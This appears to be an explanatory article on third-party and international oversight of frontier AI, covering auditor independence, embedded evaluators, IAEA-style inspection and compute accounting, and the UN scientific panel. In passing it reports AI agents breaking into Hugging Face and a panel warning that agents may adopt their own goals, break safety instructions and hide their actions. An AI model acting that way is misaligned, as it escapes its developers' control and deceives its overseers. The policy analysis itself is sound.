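# Independent oversight bodies for advanced AI: designs, timing and acceptance by states

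## What third-party oversight of AI means

Third-party oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an AI developer or a state is checked by a body that neither belongs to it nor answers to it. Other fields have long had such checks. Outside accountants audit companies' books, government inspectors visit nursing homes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. In AI, the practice is new and uneven. It matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and especially for frontier models, the most capable of these at a given time.

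*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) gives two reasons not to rely on developers to check their own AI systems. A company can miss dangers in its own product because the people looking for them share its habits of thought. It also has a financial interest in the result, and a safety team that finds a problem shortly before launch may come under pressure to narrow its question or sign off early. Yet most outside assessments still rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, so assessors learn little about models that a company runs only internally.

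### First, second and third parties

The terms "first party", "second party" and "third party" come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary from two international standards organisations, defines the first party as the provider of the thing being examined, the second party as someone with a user's interest in it, and the third party as someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A developer that tests its own AI model is a first party, a hospital chain that tests the model before buying it is a second party, and an institute that neither sells nor uses the model is a third party.

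The glossary counts even a consultant as a first party if they work on the developer's behalf and under its control. It lists regulators who protect consumers among its examples of second parties, because they represent users. By contrast, *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the US Food and Drug Administration's examination of a medical AI tool before it reaches the market as an example of a third-party audit. Classifying regulators as third parties is more useful for AI, since a regulator neither belongs to the developer nor answers to it.

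Outside firms under contract are harder to classify. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, counts the developer's contractors as second parties and reserves "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Very little of today's testing with confidential access would count as third-party under that definition, because developers usually grant such access through individually negotiated contracts. Raji and colleagues focus instead on the terms of the arrangement. They argue that an audit may be indistinguishable in practice from an internal one if the audited company picks and pays the auditor, sets the limits of the audit and need do little about the result. Their test seems better, because a strict no-contract rule would exclude almost anyone to whom a company grants access, including people who then write what they like.

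### What makes an overseer independent

ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from the control or authority of another. In practice, control over an overseer depends on who pays it, who appoints it, who grants it access, and who may publish its findings.

The evidence on how pay and appointment affect auditors is fairly good, though it comes from outside AI. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year randomised trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when paid from a common pool than when paid by the firms they inspected. They also cite studies of car inspection, where owners who may choose their inspector tend to choose lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues point out that making the fee independent of the verdict does not solve this problem, because an auditor may still worry about losing the next contract. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent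 of an audit firm's annual fees is typically considered a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor would struggle to keep each client below that threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

In six of the ten American third-party audit schemes that Raji and colleagues tabulate, the audited company selects and pays its auditor, but an official body must first recognise the auditor as qualified. Frontier AI had no comparable system when Brundage and colleagues proposed one in January 2026.

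A company can also undermine an audit by controlling what the auditor sees. One study found that audits by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, controlled the publication of an audit it had commissioned of its own product. It handled the publicity itself and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before they could read the results. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations asked for much stricter rules in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want these evaluators to see what the company's own senior risk staff see, talk to employees one on one and keep full editorial control. The company could request redactions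 only within a time limit and on a short list of grounds, such as security and privacy.

These demands can be compared with a later arrangement at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, its chief executive Sam Altman pledged to bring in outside evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations in November, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to the company's post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The stays are short, lasting six weeks for Transluce, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and four months for Apollo.

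OpenAI has kept control over its assessors mainly through appointment and access. In many cases it approves each member of an assessor's team and chooses which employees the team may speak to, and it may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security or intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026). Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so a reader might discount the article's tone. But *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, also finds that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. The terms on publication look better, since the assessors will report to the public as well as to the company, although OpenAI had earlier asked for time to fix problems before findings come out, according to *OpenAI sets out what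 safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

Evaluating an AI system and acting on the results are separate jobs, so even a fully independent evaluator may change nothing if nobody is able to act on its findings. Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before the agreement with OpenAI, that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

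### Five functions in one model release

"Oversight" covers at least five jobs. Suppose a company has trained a model, K, and plans to sell it in forty countries. In the company's own tests, K has found previously unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations.

To assess the science, a panel of researchers reviews the evidence on models like K in general, before anyone examines K itself. The panel reports, for instance, how well laboratory tests predict real attacks, or how soon this kind of ability appears in cheaper models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this work for the climate, and *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a similar commission for AI.

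Setting standards turns that knowledge into a rule. For example, governments might agree that if a model can break into well-protected systems without human guidance, its developer must notify them and add certain protections before release. An ability that triggers such a duty is called a capability threshold. In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, writes the common standards.

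Evaluating K means measuring what it can do and how it behaves. Testers have it attack a copy of a power station's network, with its built-in refusals switched off to see the worst case, and record how far it gets. The results tell them about K but very little about whether the company is honest.

Verifying compliance means checking whether the company follows the rule. Inspectors would need to establish whether the K on sale is the same model that the testers had, whether the company added the protections it described, and whether it trained a second, larger model without telling anyone. For this they need company records and interviews, and perhaps an account of compute, the processing power used to train or run models. A company could pass every evaluation of K and still fail this check because of the second model.

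Enforcement begins after someone finds a breach. A regulator fines the company, a court stops the sale, or governments cut off the supply of chips. International bodies rarely enforce rules themselves. When the IAEA's board finds a state in breach of its obligations, it reports the breach to the UN Security Council, whose member states decide what to do.

Ho and colleagues group evaluations, audits and licences under one heading, monitoring compliance. This is convenient for cataloguing institutions, but it obscures how much the demands on a state differ. An inspector has to enter the building, whereas a scientific panel can do most of its work from published papers.

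### Why an international body needs consent

A national regulator can oversee a company without its agreement because laws passed by parliament bind every company in their jurisdiction. No parliament has that authority over states. A treaty creates duties only for the states that consent to it, so an international body has the powers given by its founding treaty and any that individual members grant in later agreements. Such a body would normally reach the maker of K only through the government of the country where the company works.

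The IAEA has several such layers of consent. A state that joins the agency accepts its statute, but membership alone does not give inspectors access to the state's nuclear plants. That access requires a separate agreement on safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections the agency uses to check that nuclear material stays out of weapons. States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 agree to sign such an agreement for all their nuclear material. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have no such duty but have voluntarily opened selected civilian plants to inspectors. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access, and some states have declined it.

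The UN Security Council is a partial exception. It can impose duties on all UN members without asking each one again, because they accepted that power when they joined. But the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, each hold a veto there.

Nuclear history suggests that rival states will judge any proposed oversight body by its effect on the balance of power. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Several discuss at length the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 to hand dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority. One of these studies, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both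 wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. Other works in the review also blame secrecy and American domestic politics for the plan's failure, so the history does not yield a single rule.

### Why civilian and military AI are hard to separate

General-purpose AI and nuclear technology are both dual-use, meaning they serve civilian and military ends. Inspectors can distinguish ordinary reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, which is usually less than 5 percent in the fuel and about 90 percent in weapons-grade uranium. No similar measurement sorts general-purpose AI models into civilian and military ones.

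OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A software firm could use that ability to repair its products, and an intelligence service could use the same model file to break into them. A data centre is no easier to classify as civilian or military, because the same chips can run a bank's customer service in the morning and help military staff plan strikes in the afternoon. An inspector would see the same racks in both cases.

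Any rule about models or data centres therefore affects armed forces, whether or not its drafters intended it to. A rule can instead cover only certain uses and include a military exemption, which excludes defence or national security from its scope. But the overseer must then largely trust the state to say which uses are exempt.

Diplomats also use "dual-use" in a looser sense. At a Security Council meeting on AI risk in September 2026, France argued that AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That concern covers criminals and terrorists as well as armies. States will probably find it easier to cooperate against those groups than to let others inspect their own forces.

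### What "before advanced systems exist" can still mean

Oversight is proactive if the body is in place before the systems it is meant to oversee, rather than set up after they have caused harm. There are few historical examples of this. Brundage and colleagues observe that in many industries independent scrutiny began only after a major disaster. The IAEA opened twelve years after the first nuclear test.

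The phrase is partly out of date for AI. In 2023 Ho and colleagues used "advanced" to mean any highly capable, general-purpose system, and such systems clearly exist by late 2026. Frontier models already do much research and cyber work, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. A body founded now to deal with that ability would be late. "Before the next frontier model" is no better as a deadline, because developers keep releasing new models.

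So a proposal to set up oversight "before" advanced AI arrives needs to name the kind of system it means. Two kinds are still to come: systems that would run AI research without people, and systems that would outperform people across most work. They may not arrive at the same time. The first kind particularly worries overseers because models might then improve faster than anyone could rewrite the rules or train inspectors. Whether an oversight body could be ready in time depends on its lead time, which is the time between the decision to build it and the arrival of the systems it is meant to oversee. Forecasters disagree widely about how long that will be.

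### Four positions

Supporters of an inspection agency, as proposed in the 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, want states to found a body like the IAEA now, with the right to carry out on-site inspections. Others would start with a scientific panel, common standards and a stability board where governments discuss dangers as they appear, and would add inspections when states are ready for them. Advocates of auditing want national laws that require companies to admit independent auditors, many of them private. Opponents of any standing international body would leave AI to national governments and narrow agreements between them. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios took a similar line in September 2026, when he warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

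## The case for an international inspection agency now

The argument for an inspection agency begins with the harm advanced AI could do. If a model that can break into well-protected systems escapes its developer's control, or someone steals a copy, the copies can cross borders within hours and no government can recall them. A country's strict laws would not protect it from a mistake made in a country without them. Regulators of cars or medicines learn much from accidents, but an accident with a very capable AI system might leave people unable to correct it. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, add that a system may improve quickly during training, so a check on the finished model could come too late.

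Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, argued that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products. He made the argument in September 2026, after people inside the leading AI companies had warned about the pace of their own work. The incidents of that summer give him some support. The break-in at Hugging Face did no irreversible damage, so it is weak evidence that such damage is likely, but it shows that one of the richest developers can lose control of its own agents.

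Governments also have trouble checking their rivals alone. Satellites can find a large data centre by its power lines and cooling plant, but their images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to train a more capable model. Belfield (2024) recounts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War, and that the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites, seismographs and spies. Those methods worked tolerably well for missile silos but would reveal much less about a training run, and a government that suspects a rival of racing ahead has a reason to race too. Inspectors could break this cycle, because they would also let a state that keeps to the rules prove it.

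Finally, it takes years to train inspectors, develop methods and build trust. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and Belfield notes that its model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after its founding. Supporters conclude that states should start before they feel an urgent need. The argument about rivals seems the hardest of these to answer, since it holds even if the danger turns out to be moderate.

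### How the IAEA checks a state

Suppose a country without nuclear weapons has signed a safeguards agreement and runs a plant that makes reactor fuel containing plutonium. Its government first declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and gives the agency the plant's design, so that inspectors know where material enters, where workers store it and where someone could remove it. The government then reports deliveries, shipments and other changes in the stock.

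The next step is accounting, which is bookkeeping in kilograms. For each period, the agency works out:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If the plant opens the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180, it should hold 520. If staff measure only 517, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Instrument error or material stuck in pipes could cause such a gap, so it does not prove theft. Inspectors check whether measurement error could explain the gap and compare it with 8 kilograms, which the agency treats as roughly enough plutonium for one bomb.

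Inspectors then visit the plant to check its records against what is there. They count and weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory and interview staff. They leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves material between visits. In countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol, they can also visit sites the government has not declared as nuclear and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. These traces can reveal enrichment long after the equipment is gone.

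When inspectors find something the state cannot explain, they report it to the agency's director general, who takes it to the Board of Governors. The process becomes political here because the board consists of 35 member states. The board decides whether the state has broken its agreement and can ask the state to correct the problem.

The IAEA reports a breach to the Security Council, which may demand cooperation, impose sanctions or do nothing. The agency itself can do little more than withdraw its technical help and suspend a member's privileges.

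States put up with all this partly because they gain from it. The IAEA's statute also gives it the job of spreading peaceful nuclear technology, which is why it is often said to have a dual mandate. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Belfield explains, allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with safeguards. A government that refuses inspectors will therefore struggle to buy fuel.

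### The same steps for AI

For AI, a government would declare data centres, chips and training runs. Belfield's plan starts with national laws requiring companies to tell their government before they begin a training run above a set amount of compute. When he wrote, several governments had settled on thresholds around 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Companies would also report large data centres and large cloud-computing jobs for foreign customers. A registry of advanced chips could begin with reports from just six firms: the chip designer Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The government would pass the relevant information to the international agency.

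Chips are easier to count than plutonium, since they come as separate items and can carry serial numbers. But an inspector who has counted them still does not know what they did, so the agency would also need records of computing time. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, would perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a day if training used 40 percent of that capacity. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would occupy the whole site for about 29 days. Anyone hiding such a run would have to explain away a month of the site's work or spread the run over many sites.

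Inspectors would mainly visit the largest data centres. Belfield suggests they check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with remote monitoring, which would limit what inspectors learn about trade secrets. He thinks international oversight could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. Inspectors would probably also need to visit those companies' offices, because the staff there know what each run was for.

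Referral to the Security Council is the hardest step to carry over from nuclear inspection to AI. Diverting plutonium is a clearly defined breach, and inspectors can measure the material. With AI, many different things could go wrong, as the earlier example of Model K shows. If K's maker secretly trained a second, larger model, or if its government hid a data centre or turned inspectors away, the agency could establish the breach as a fact. A dispute over whether K's test results reveal a dangerous ability would be a much worse ground for referral, because experts can disagree about such results in good faith. A developer that reaches a capability threshold and reports it has broken no rule. States would then need to meet and decide what to do, but only concealment should go to the Security Council.

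Even a clear case of noncompliance might stall at the UN Security Council, where the United States and China hold vetoes. An agency for AI would need another source of pressure, and the proposals differ widely on what it should be.

### Who may train advanced models

Belfield would let companies continue building frontier models under inspection. His International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor whether states and companies follow them, and share the benefits of AI, following the IAEA's dual mandate. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would put pressure on states to comply. Under this agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield thinks this would work because newer chips quickly outclass old ones, so a country cannot rely on a stockpile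 for long. Production also depends on a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

The chip agreement would put real pressure on countries that import chips but very little on the United States, which controls much of the supply and is home to most of the leading developers. Belfield considers an agency of American allies without China more likely than one that includes it, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at existing chip controls and Western fear of espionage. That may be realistic, but such an agency could not inspect the rival that worries Washington most, which would make the case for inspection much weaker.

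Belfield's plan is also less immediate than his analogy suggests. Government AI safety institutes first test models and share methods, international summits then turn those methods into standards, and an agency begins by comparing companies' published promises with their conduct. Trial inspections of data centres come last, and he says building the institutions may take years or decades.

Hausenloy and colleagues want an international laboratory, MAGIC, to be the only place that may develop advanced AI. Member states would ban every other training run above a compute limit, order cloud companies to block such runs, and check one another's enforcement. They would also restrict chip exports to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and would build more capable ones only after proving the earlier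 ones safe. All members would share the benefits.

The suggested limit was 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, twenty times as much, so the ban would cover new models of a kind that companies were already selling in 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that concentrating research in one place could slow down work on safety, and that a laboratory open to scientists from every member state would be hard to keep secure. They do not discuss whether states would ever agree to the ban. Unlike an inspection agency, MAGIC would also build the most dangerous systems itself. In the terms of product testing, this would make it a first party, so someone else would have to oversee it.

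The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, goes further still. In late 2025 it published a draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track chips to enforce the cap and forbid research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. People could keep using existing AI applications. The agreement's drafters accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

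Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a futures think tank, proposes a treaty with a wider aim. His paper *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* deals with AI that can handle new problems about as well as people can. Governments would agree in advance on the conditions such a system must meet, and auditors would certify it for a licence before the public could use it. Glenn argues that a yearly audit, like that of a company's accounts, would be useless because the system might rewrite its own code. Auditing would have to run continuously, with an automatic off-switch if the system failed. In one of his scenarios, a UN agency helps to govern these systems and the treaty authorises Interpol to freeze any that are unlicensed. Interpol mostly passes information between national police forces and cannot make arrests, so states would have to give it a power quite unlike those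 it has.

Inspectors would have very different jobs under these plans. Under Belfield's, they would check that known companies follow the rules at known sites, and the system could survive an occasional lapse. Under MAGIC or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, they would have to be confident that nobody anywhere was running a forbidden project. Glenn's auditors would watch systems in use, which could mean tracking many copies long after training had ended. The IAEA is a reasonable model for the first job, but it has had much more trouble with the second and has never done anything like the third.

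### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, Støre and Finland's president Alexander Stubb took the idea of an international institution to the United Nations. The text they launched, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to judge the risks. It calls on governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability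 thresholds.

This is much weaker than a proposal for an inspection agency. Agreeing to "explore" an institution does not commit anyone to founding one, and an institution could "enable" verification without employing inspectors. The text names no existing body as a model. It is also not binding, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the text leaves the thresholds for later negotiation.

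The two leaders themselves drew the comparison with the IAEA. Støre did so at the launch, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred a similar body within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays the interview, takes this as a reference to President Trump's dislike of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 would take up the subject, because those groups are smaller and more focused.

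The first signatories were 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and Türkiye. The United Arab Emirates, which Belfield had named as a chip importer that might resent controls, was also represented. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

Reports of later support are patchy. A day after the launch, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, one country more than on the original list. DCNews reported 22 states, probably because it counted each leader as a country. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres also welcomed the initiative and repeated its request that states explore an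 institution.

France has moved closer to the idea of an agency without necessarily accepting it. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together to sign a separate declaration, the Paris Call. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories, along with companies such as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories credit the September text with helping lay the groundwork and promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, but they would have national authorities oversee compliance with safety standards. They also do not seem to have settled whether to mention verification. The version in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the areas that need immediate results,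 while the Canadian version omits it.

### Objections to the nuclear model

Belfield argues that training a frontier model is a very physical process. Critics of an IAEA for AI often object that software is not uranium, and he accepts that anyone who has a trained model can copy the file almost for free. But he expected that by 2030 the largest training runs might need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the nuclear one. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

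This reply works for the largest training runs until they finish, but it is little help afterwards. An agency that had watched every hour of K's training could do nothing about a stolen copy. A finished run also leaves no physical trace comparable to uranium dust, so inspectors who arrived late would depend on records that the operator could have altered.

The reply also assumes that dangerous models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the compute limit over time. That would adapt the rule to new technology, but each reduction would cover more companies and smaller data centres, until inspectors lost the advantage of having only a few places to visit.

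Another objection is that the IAEA has failed to stop some nuclear programmes. Belfield replies briefly that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at building consensus on safeguards, promoting nuclear energy and monitoring for breaches, and that 92 percent of UN member states belong to it. But wide membership is weak evidence that inspectors catch states that cheat, and the best-known failures deserve a closer look than he gives them.

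Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq pursued a bomb in secret while inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. The inspectors were looking in the wrong places, and states responded by drafting the Additional Protocol. In North Korea, by contrast, the inspectors did their job. In 1992 the agency's samples did not match the country's account of how much plutonium it had produced, and the board referred the case to the Security Council the following year. But the states that received the warning could not agree on a way to stop the programme, or were unwilling to do what that required, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

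So the record supports a modest version of Belfield's claim. Inspection makes cheating slower and riskier, and it can give other states years of warning. For AI the warning might be far shorter, since a training run takes weeks or months. This weakens the opening argument for an agency, because catching most cheats some time after they start is not good enough if a single hidden run could do irreversible harm. An agency with the IAEA's record would be more useful against dangers that build gradually, such as a state quietly assembling data centres beyond an agreed limit.

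The remaining objection from critics is that states agreed about the risk of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about the risk of AI. When Belfield wrote, he saw remarkable agreement among the leading states that frontier AI could threaten national security. He conceded that scientists did not agree on the dangers of future models, but expected evaluations of new models to provide the missing evidence.

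By late 2026 many more politicians and scientists had accepted that the danger from advanced AI was serious. In October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting for models with advanced cyber abilities. They also wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

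But those who agree that a danger exists have not agreed on who should deal with it. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in the same month that the EU's own AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges after the Paris meeting but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. American policy has shifted more sharply. In January 2025, Trump revoked a 2023 presidential order that Belfield counted among the foundations of his plan. Belfield's reply therefore answers the scientific half of the objection better than the political half. It also gives some support to those who would begin with a scientific panel, because it relies on shared evidence to persuade states to accept inspections that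 many of them do not yet want.

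## The case for starting with science, standards and a stability board

Gradualists would build weak international bodies first and strengthen them later. They share much of the worry behind the proposed inspection agency but doubt that the most important states would admit inspectors now. They would rather have a modest body soon than wait while governments negotiate a stronger one.

A government risks little by joining a body that only publishes reports or compares ways of testing models. But inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, so before signing, a government will want to settle exactly what they may see. Negotiating those limits takes longer and gives opponents more to attack.

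Gradualists also want states to agree on facts before they agree on rules. Negotiators who disagree about what models can do will disagree about where to set a capability threshold, and a threshold chosen too early may soon be useless. A standing scientific body could keep thresholds up to date, and states could give it more powers once they had seen how it behaved.

The ozone treaties are the best precedent for this approach. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on research but did not limit any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve the use of the main gases damaging the ozone layer and to restrict trade in them with countries outside the treaty. In 1990 they decided to phase these gases out.

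Climate negotiations began in much the same way, with a scientific panel in 1988 and a framework treaty in 1992, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Agreement on the facts helps, but states still weigh what they would lose under a rule. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for the ozone-damaging gases, whereas giving up fossil fuels meant rebuilding whole economies. AI is probably more like fossil fuels in this respect, because governments see frontier models as a source of wealth and military strength.

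### The UN's scientific panel

The UN already has a scientific body for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No state asked for a vote, according to the Assembly's record.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General proposed the final list, and the General Assembly appointed the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

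The panel's job is to assess existing research in a yearly report and in shorter briefs on subjects it chooses. It cannot set rules, enforce them or order a company to hand over data, so its influence depends on publicity. The co-chairs may address the General Assembly up to twice a year, and they present the yearly report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts at most two days.

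The resolution gives the panel no budget. The UN supports it from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may make donations, which the UN must publish. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure does not remove them. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind. Canada is investing $150 million in Bengio's work on safer AI, according to Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*. Forty leading experts without such ties would be hard to find, so the panel also needs to work openly. Britain asked the members to publish their working methods.

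The resolution limits both the panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain", which probably made it easier for states to accept. But civilians and armed forces can use the same model, so the panel may see only part of the risk that model poses.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The panel mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Policymakers need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. According to the panel (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. It puts the American share of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75 percent and China's at 15 percent.

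The panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face break-in, followed on 21 September. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel concludes that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

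The brief appeared just over two months after the break-in. The UN's climate panel could hardly work at that speed, because governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The AI panel's findings need no such approval, so the panel can react to events quickly, but governments may find it easier to ignore a text they had no part in.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel misread the incident by treating a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a technical problem with the model. They also find the panel opaque. Dignum was a member of the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she does not oppose the idea of one. The criticism of the panel's diagnosis seems partly right. The panel did mention the neglected security, but it gave more weight to how companies train agents. Even a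 body that only reports facts influences which rules states will consider, because a technical diagnosis leads to better training methods and a corporate one to fines and lawsuits.

The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that several panel members warned against apocalyptic language on the day of the brief. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about the risks from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree. If the panel keeps to that distinction, governments that reject its policy leanings could still use its evidence.

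The politics have been less encouraging. The United States let the founding resolution pass in 2025, but in February 2026 it demanded a vote on the members and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost by 117 votes to 2, joined only by Paraguay, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia. The American delegate said the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies", as quoted by Inquirer.

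The American vote against the panel is awkward for gradualists, because supporting it required states to cede almost no authority, and the panel still lost American support within six months. But the vote did the panel little harm. Two Americans serve on it, and it has published its work on time. By contrast, an inspection agency would have far less to do if the home country of most leading developers refused to join.

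### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose oversight of civilian AI meets agreed standards. National regulators would license developers and enforce the rules, and the organisation would audit the regulators.

The idea comes partly from aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities and leaves them to oversee the airlines. It also resembles the work of the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere then take more care with customers from those countries. Member states fund both bodies and could fund an AI organisation in the same way.

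The pressure to comply would come from trade restrictions. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest that certification could depend on adopting these trade rules. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would risk losing its own certification.

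Suppose Country B has joined and a company there sells AI software for designing medical devices. B's regulator must test powerful models before release and must be able to suspend a licence. The organisation's auditors read B's law, which looks sound. They check twenty licence files and find that the regulator approved fourteen models without testing them, because it has six technical staff and companies keep hiring them away. The organisation gives B a year to correct this. B's finance ministry refuses to raise salaries, and B loses its certificate when the year ends.

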